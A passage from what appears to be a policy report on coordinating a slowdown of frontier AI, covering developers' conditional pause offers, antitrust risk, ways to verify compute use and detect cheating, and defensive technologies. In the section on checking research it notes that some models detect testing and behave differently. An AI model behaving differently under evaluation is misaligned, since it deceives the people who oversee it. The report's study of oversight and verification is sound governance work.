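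The word "expect" makes this a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic didn't name the other developers or say how long a pause would last, but it acknowledged that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to adjudicate. It also thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country. That puts Anthropic close to the companies in the five-developer example that asked for five.

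By late July, when employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also talking about a slower pace. He had discussed the need for one with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So a leading developer can pause training on its own, at least briefly and after a serious scare.

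On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) leaves the terms for the companies to negotiate together, but calls for a framework that third parties can verify independently. The legislators did not want it to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

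Nine days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers to come. Current models are a far better subject for alignment research, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

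1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two depend on people outside the company. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so his proposal was milder than the pause Anthropic had discussed in June. It also required fewer partners at the start, since companies in democratic countries could begin without China.

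The heads of the other big American developers responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. The substance of their support varied a good deal. According to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Altman called independent evaluators a great idea and said that OpenAI "will do the same". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but wanted to reassess parts of the plan. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, and warned against leaving control to a handful of companies.

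The only specific commitment that a rival matched was to let evaluators in. This is useful, and OpenAI's quick answer suggests a company can sometimes start a trend by going first. But a company can let evaluators in without losing any of its lead. None of these statements specified a number of companies, a limit on progress or a date, so nobody could yet apply the largest-group rule to them.

A few days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). OpenAI also said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Anthropic went public in November. In October, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad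 exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). As of early December, the companies had apparently not published an agreed limit, and the legislators' framework did not exist.

### Who judges, and what breaking a promise costs

A conditional commitment is only as reliable as the judgement about whether its condition holds, and under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic largely makes that judgement itself. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy and proposes changes with the chief executive. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give the public advance notice. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks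 whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

Promises that depend on what rivals do are even harder to judge, because the company must also assess what other companies keep secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It can then honestly conclude that the evidence about its competitors isn't strong enough to require slowing down. A company that wanted to race could dishonestly claim the same thing, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference.

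Embedded evaluators would help with this because they could watch a training run as it happens, and each company might trust them more than it trusts its rivals. In Amodei's description, though, they would check, report and help assess alignment but could not stop a run. Access can also depend on the company's goodwill. White notes that, shortly before the September essay, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing.

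So far, companies that break their promises have mainly damaged their reputations. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. If they are right, Anthropic's change also made other companies' offers harder to believe.

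If a company would gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a pause and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it on financial grounds alone. Bad publicity may not cost the company that much. Companies could increase the penalty by signing contracts with large fines or by leaving deposits that they would forfeit if they cheated. But under American competition law, a formal agreement like this is much riskier than an informal one.

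### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing products.

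Felstead thinks safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not defend themselves by arguing that it wasn't. A court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would harm many people who never bought the product, but companies would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

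The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to join in, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. That is easier to defend than a pact, but it still carries some risk because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

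Shared triggers, inspections and penalties make a company's promise to its rivals believable, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A promise about the company's own models largely avoids this problem, because the company can make and keep it alone.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the supposed slowdown. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance, and describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint cites no internal documents, but uses Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company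 slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules.

A court may well decide that agreeing with an essay is not a conspiracy, particularly when nobody set any terms. But assurance contracts would be legally riskier, because if each company announced how many rivals would have to pause before it did, the plaintiffs' description of offer and acceptance would fit much better.

Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law has to change. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of competition experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Several suggested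 business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. Such a letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

Others distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of it, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). One of the Chamber's experts pointed out that industries have long used safety standards to keep out competitors. A pause that froze the current ranking of AI companies would benefit the leading ones.

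Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law instead of conspiring with its rivals. Congress would set the trigger, which would also address the complaint that companies judge themselves. But this requires a willing legislature, and the companies made conditional offers partly because they didn't have one.

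### Whether the condition is an excuse to race

Critics suspect that a company can promise to stop under conditions it never expects to see, and get credit for the promise while it keeps racing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could end humanity and then choosing to "race ahead anyway". Mowshowitz, who worries far more about AI than Sacks does, made a related complaint about an earlier essay by Amodei. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that Amodei commits himself to racing by saying that others will go ahead regardless.

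The critics have a point, because a conditional promise commits a developer to less when its condition is less likely to be met. Anthropic's June statement made slowing down conditional on developers in several countries stopping, and on methods of checking them that didn't yet exist. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes this as an extremely complex process of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down. If that is right, Anthropic could keep its promise without ever slowing down.

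A company that had promised nothing and would have raced anyway does no extra harm by adding an offer to stop. But Anthropic had promised to pause, and it withdrew that promise as it moved towards conditions that depend on rivals. If Anthropic would not have kept the promise, or if pausing alone would not have helped, the loss was mostly one of trust.

Anthropic replies that a lone pause would change which developer is ahead without giving society the deliberation it needs. The running example supports this, but its figures depend on the developer being more careful than its rivals. As Felstead notes, every developer may believe this about itself and so conclude that it should keep going, but at least some of them must be wrong.

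The entrepreneur Jeremy Howard, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), suggests that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research and give everyone else access to it. The leader could do this without waiting for anyone. Howard, who doesn't want to slow AI down, says that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That seems wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rival would then be the leader and would have to accept the same restriction, so the idea also depends on other companies' cooperation. The leader would still have to give something up immediately, which makes the proposal a better test of sincerity than a commitment with a distant condition.

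A fair way to judge a conditional promise is by what the company does to make the condition come true. By this standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. It has invited evaluators in and called for coordination, and Amodei's plan could begin without China, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall thought even the June proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed shortly before. But Anthropic has not said which companies' agreement would be enough, or how much it would then slow down. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing those details, although its lawyers would probably want the government's permission first.

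## Verifying that others have slowed

If a developer or country promises to slow down when its rivals do, it needs a way to check whether they have. Without verification, a government that would accept a joint slowdown may refuse to sign an agreement, because the other side could sign and then race in secret.

### How checking changes the choice

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, joint restraint is worth 0.45 to each country, racing while its rival holds back is worth 0.5, and a joint race is worth 0.25. If nobody can check compliance, each country does best by signing an agreement and then cheating.

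Now suppose there is a probability *d* that your rival catches you in time and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth

0.25*d* + 0.5(1 − *d*),

which is less than 0.45 when *d* is above 20%. Checks that would miss nearly four cheats out of five could still make honesty the better choice, because an undetected cheat gains only 0.05 and a detected one loses 0.2. A government that saw little danger in a race would lose less if it were caught, so deterring it would take a higher chance of detection.

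In the stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat if it expects the other to hold back, so inspections help by giving two honest governments a reason to believe each other.

### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the computing a country declares from the computing it might hide. For declared computing, inspectors would confirm that AI models came from the reported training runs and have the properties the rules require. They would also look for unreported work in known data centres, and for secret data centres or scattered collections of chips.

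Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could be enough to verify compliance if fully built, and a cheater would have to get past all of them. The layers are not completely independent, because a secret project with a few very loyal employees would be hard to catch through either whistleblowers or interviews.

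The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so it does not affect ordinary users or small laboratories. A treaty that also banned some kinds of research would need further checks, because research can begin with very few chips.

### Counting the chips

Chip accounting means knowing where the world's AI chips are. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors at those factories could record where each new chip goes. Owners would declare the chips they already have, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure they aren't moved.

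*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at distributed training, which lets many separate sites train one model. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

Chips might eventually report their locations. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and a quick enough response would show that it was close to the server that sent the signal. Countries could then make fewer visits, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its responses from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

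Verification is easier because ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Ordinary devices are also a poor substitute for AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

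The project's Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, relies heavily on chip accounting. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

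The figure seems to come from a forecast of how much computing power a determined cheat could hide. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently.

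The top of that range nearly matches the missing 1.5%. But the supplement's range is a share of the world's computing power, whereas *Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5% to China's own chips. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding 14% of its own. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

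Many chips can already go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Sellers' records may name a false buyer for smuggled chips, so investigators would need other evidence to find them.

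Public information would not be enough to verify a slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems compiled from public sources, which covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments should do much better because they can demand company records and send inspectors, but no two rivals have yet tried to count each other's chips.

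### Looking inside data centres

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, look for unexplained equipment and question the staff. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. No country has done this yet, perhaps partly because it would have to accuse another country and say where to look.

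AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to staff, hardware and company records could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible if they see everything. But an inspector who finds the expected number of chips can't tell just by looking at them whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

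One way to find out is compute accounting:

1. The owner keeps a log of every job that its chips run.
2. Inspectors pick some of these jobs and re-run parts of them in a separate data centre that both sides trust.
3. Sensors measure power use or other physical signs of how much work the chips did.
4. Inspectors add up the jobs they have verified and check whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

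Even small gaps in monitoring could hide a lot of computing. If inspectors can account for 97% of the time of a data centre's 100,000 chips, the unexplained 3% equals 3,000 chips running continuously. A cheat might also write a job that looked harmless and gave the right answers when inspectors re-ran parts of it, while doing forbidden work elsewhere. Researchers still need reliable tests for such fakes, and rivals would first have to build a data centre that they both trusted.

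Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add them to existing data centres. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unsolved engineering problems. For example, splitting the light in an optical fibre may leave the signal too weak, and factories would have to make enough taps that could handle the traffic. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration in a data centre that only runs finished models.

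Security features inside chips could give the most precise record of what the chips do. But a country would have to trust a rival's supplier not to have built in a secret way around those features, and owners might have to replace older chips.

A cruder method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly, but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across groups. This would block large training runs and still allow small experiments within each group. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code.

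Estimates of when these methods will be ready vary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* estimates one to two years. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the hardware checks until research makes substantial progress. If governments signed an agreement now, they would have to rely mainly on physical inspections and on what people told them.

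### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can already intercept communications, recruit informants and follow payments for chips or staff. Washington and Moscow agreed in their nuclear treaties, from SALT I to New START, not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave much physical trace. An agency that finds good evidence may also be unable to show it to other countries without exposing its source.

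Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial wrongdoing, giving them 10–30% of the penalties it collected. Scher suggests that AI programmes also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lie detectors are too unreliable to prove anything but might help inspectors decide where to investigate.

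A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 63% with 100 employees and 18% with 20. Real employees would influence one another, and a government could choose the most loyal, so the true chances might be much lower. They would also fall as AI systems took over the research and the project needed fewer people.

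### Checking research

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for enforcing restrictions on research, but secret data centres would weaken many of them. Peter Barnett studied the algorithmic improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half required fewer than eight H100-equivalents of computing power to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

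Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. This gives inspectors another chance to find undeclared methods, by reviewing the code for training runs in monitored data centres. A secret laboratory might invent a better algorithm, but it would risk discovery by using it on the world's largest machines.

AI systems could do much of this review and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not have to read a company's code. The inspectors would have to make sure the company submitted all of its code and that nobody could trick the reviewing AI. They could also test new models for unexplained improvements, although some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

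These methods work best while research still depends on people. Once AI systems can do the research, a country needs only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model to continue in secret. Scher therefore considers undiscovered data centres the hardest problem.

### Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous

Better algorithms could let even a small hidden project catch up with a paused leader, as Carlsmith warned. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every *h* months, a project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power matches the leader's frozen models after

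*h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could make up the difference once the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about 3.3 times (log₂ 10). At the eight-month halving time Epoch AI estimated in 2024, that would take about 27 months, in line with Carlsmith's example.

Newer estimates of the halving time are shorter, some much shorter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's figure alongside a 2025 guess by Amodei, equivalent to a halving time of six months, and a rate from Gundlach and colleagues, equivalent to about seven and a half months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far. It gets a halving time of two months from a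 weighted average across levels, or 2.9 months from the median.

| Source of the estimate | Halving time | Catch-up with a tenth of the computing power | Catch-up with 1.5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 8 months | 27 months | 48 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.5 months | 25 months | 45 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 6 months | 20 months | 36 months |
| MIRI, median | 2.9 months | 10 months | 18 months |
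| MIRI, weighted average | 2 months | 7 months | 12 months |

MIRI's figures describe how quickly others can cheaply match what the best models already do, which is the secret project's task. Some of that speed may come from training on stronger models' outputs. A secret project with access to the frozen models could use this method to catch up with them, but not to surpass them.

The formula also assumes that algorithms improve as fast during a pause as before it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a third of its earlier rate, the 27 months would become about 80, and MIRI's seven would become about 20. Automated research could instead speed up progress and shorten both periods.

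Small projects may also gain less from new algorithms than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* measures an algorithm's benefit by how much it reduces the computing power needed to reach a given performance, and examines whether that benefit depends on the size of the training run. Scher cites evidence that it does for several of the most important improvements. If a new method cut the computing power needed for a huge run by 90% but for a small run by only half, estimates based on historical averages would overstate the danger of a small hidden project.

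*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The last column of the table differs because it concerns matching a frozen model. The plan would also hold back algorithmic research while building many more monitored data centres. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of this choice explains that algorithms can spread to a secret project but chips can't. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers may still discover an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman system on modest hardware. In that case, knowing where 98.5% of the chips are would offer little protection.

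### Why the time to react gets shorter

Inspectors have to find a violation early enough for someone to respond. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. In the model described earlier, a follower that starts six months behind and cheats from the first day of a joint pause catches up in 12 months. The response window is those 12 months minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets this restart time at zero in the main example.

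The time available to detect cheating shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement. After a year of pausing, a follower that began to cheat would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years it would need 5.7 months. The gap in capability hasn't changed, but both countries have kept installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. Checks that take ten months to find a violation would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

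Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each, undetected cheating 3.2 and a race 1.0. If a country caught cheating ends up in a race, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

If inspectors find an existing violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they find it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Restraint yields a payoff only 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both limits on *m* can be met only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

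The window falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Changing the assumptions moves the date:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
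| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Matched safety research makes the pause less dangerous, and so more valuable to both countries. With cheaper monitoring, the calculation stops applying after month 31.8 because the example's 36-month pause would then end before a cheating country could catch up, so the figure does not mark the point where the pause collapses.

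If the follower were equally equipped but still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it at the start would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Reducing the cost of monitoring matters most between close rivals, and halving it would allow even these two countries to begin an agreement.

The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented, so the dates are useful mainly for comparing arrangements. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the leader's response window stays at 12 months. If the leader's window shrank similarly, the agreement might hold only until month 12.4. Gan treats the moment when the follower passes the frozen leader as decisive, although in the model a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to reach the most advanced AI.

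Computing power may also grow more slowly than the doubling every six months that Gan uses. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If the total stock grew at that rate, the response window would shrink more slowly. The same would be true if every new chip went to a monitored data centre, as Plan A proposes, because a secret programme would have only the chips it had already hidden.

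The 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, this would cost each country 5.2 in Gan's units, about twice what the agreement is worth. Checks would have to become much cheaper than Gan assumes to reliably catch cheating as well as deter it.

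### Lessons from a missile treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country declared what it had and where, and the other's inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and returned at short notice to look for anything left over.

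For 13 years, each side also kept inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other's country. The Americans were at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, so the inspectors could measure and X-ray what left the plant to make sure no SS-20 was inside, without learning everything about the SS-25.

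The treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept foreign inspectors at sensitive military sites. It was also relatively easy to check because it banned an entire class of missile, so finding a single one after the deadline would have proved a violation. A system for tracking chips could use the same lists, factory monitors and surprise visits. But a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one doing permitted work, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

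The regular inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. A ban on AI development meant to last for decades would need inspections for just as long. Governments would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a violation. As Gan notes, a 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having time to respond.

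### The cost of letting inspectors in

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the openness a country needs to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other. Gan's model leaves out this danger and counts only the resources that monitoring requires.

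Inspectors checking whether a country has slowed its AI development might learn how to copy a valuable algorithm, where to aim a cyberattack or what a military system can do. A list of data centres would also show an attacker what to target. The leading country has more secrets to lose, and the weaker one may fear that inspectors will reveal how far behind it is.

Plan A would let researchers everywhere see almost everything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results, but not the models' weights, the numbers that make them work. An employee of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, describes the plan this way in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The writer thinks such openness would make it almost trivial to check whether rules are being followed, and would help outsiders notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. But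 it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

Openness about research could also make cheating more rewarding. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that if American and Chinese officials were always present in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about any extremely efficient algorithm. Each could then run it on hidden chips. Openness therefore works best when governments have good control of the chips.

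The hardware methods could reduce this conflict. An ideal network tap would confirm that a data centre was obeying the rules and reveal nothing else. Rivals would still have to inspect the tap, since either might suspect the other of turning it into a spying device.

Governments could also misuse these tools at home, for example by using software that monitors AI researchers to suppress dissent or legitimate research. A device that can switch off chips would give great power to whoever controlled it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk because they don't require constant surveillance.

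The least intrusive verification methods are among the least developed. If governments wait for a crisis before developing them, they may have to choose between exposing their secrets and going without an agreement. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures. The two countries could test equipment together in a data centre that holds nothing secret, before either agrees to slow down.

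## Defensive technologies and safer kinds of AI

A company, government or charity can pursue some new options without its rivals' agreement. It can fund technologies that protect people from dangerous uses of AI, or build a kind of AI that is less likely to become dangerous. These options would not stop an AI race, but they might make it less deadly.

### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He doubted that people could block a dangerous technology forever, but thought they could often influence which technologies came first. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. With nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build the weapons.

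A helpful technology can make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or replace it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) cites low-emission energy as a precedent for prioritizing such technologies, since governments have deliberately advanced it ahead of more polluting energy sources.

The order matters even if people eventually invent everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new tool lets terrorists start a pandemic. Each year there is a 3% chance that someone does, until a defence arrives that stops such attacks completely. If the defence comes six years after the tool, the chance of an attack in the meantime is

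1 − 0.97⁶ = 17%.

If funders bring the defence forward by five years, the chance falls to 3%, although the world ends up with the same two technologies. Delaying the tool by five years would lower the chance just as much, but everyone able to build it would have to hold back, whereas a single funder can pay for the defence.

For this to work, someone has to foresee the danger and the defence and be able to affect when each arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they consider AI and synthetic biology promising cases. People also have to use the defence, and the research mustn't help attackers more than defenders. If the research also brought the attackers' tool forward by six years, the dangerous gap would grow from six years to seven.

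Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, and the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants faster progress in technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. His argument is partly political. Where defence is easy, people have less need of a powerful authority to protect them, much as mountains helped the Swiss govern themselves. So d/acc appeals to people who fear that a slowdown would concentrate power.

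The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, worked with Buterin and others on a scenario of a d/acc future in which local electricity grids keep running when the main grid fails. One reader objected that batteries able to store several days' power are still far too expensive. The scenario also includes a warning that rich communities might become resilient while poor ones stay vulnerable.

In addition to defensive technologies, Buterin has discussed a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. This idea, from a 2025 follow-up essay, would require international cooperation.

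### A head start against a pandemic

The best evidence that early defensive work saves lives comes from the COVID-19 vaccines. After the coronavirus outbreaks of 2003 and 2012, American government scientists and their university partners studied the spike protein these viruses use to enter cells. The protein changes shape easily, which makes it a poor target for a vaccine. By 2017 the researchers had shown that two small changes to the MERS virus's spike could hold it in the right shape.

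The same technique worked on the new virus in 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health chose a vaccine design within days of the virus's genome being published in January, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. In December, Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that used the same two changes. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use.

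Governments now want vaccines even faster than this. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) used a model to estimate that a coronavirus vaccine ready 100 days after scientists identified the virus would have saved about 8 million more lives. Funding the earlier research would not have required negotiating with a rival. But these benefits may not carry over to a deliberate attack, because someone designing a weapon might choose a virus that existing vaccines don't stop.

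### Finding software flaws before attackers do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched a large project to defend software. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free usage. The model found flaws including one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

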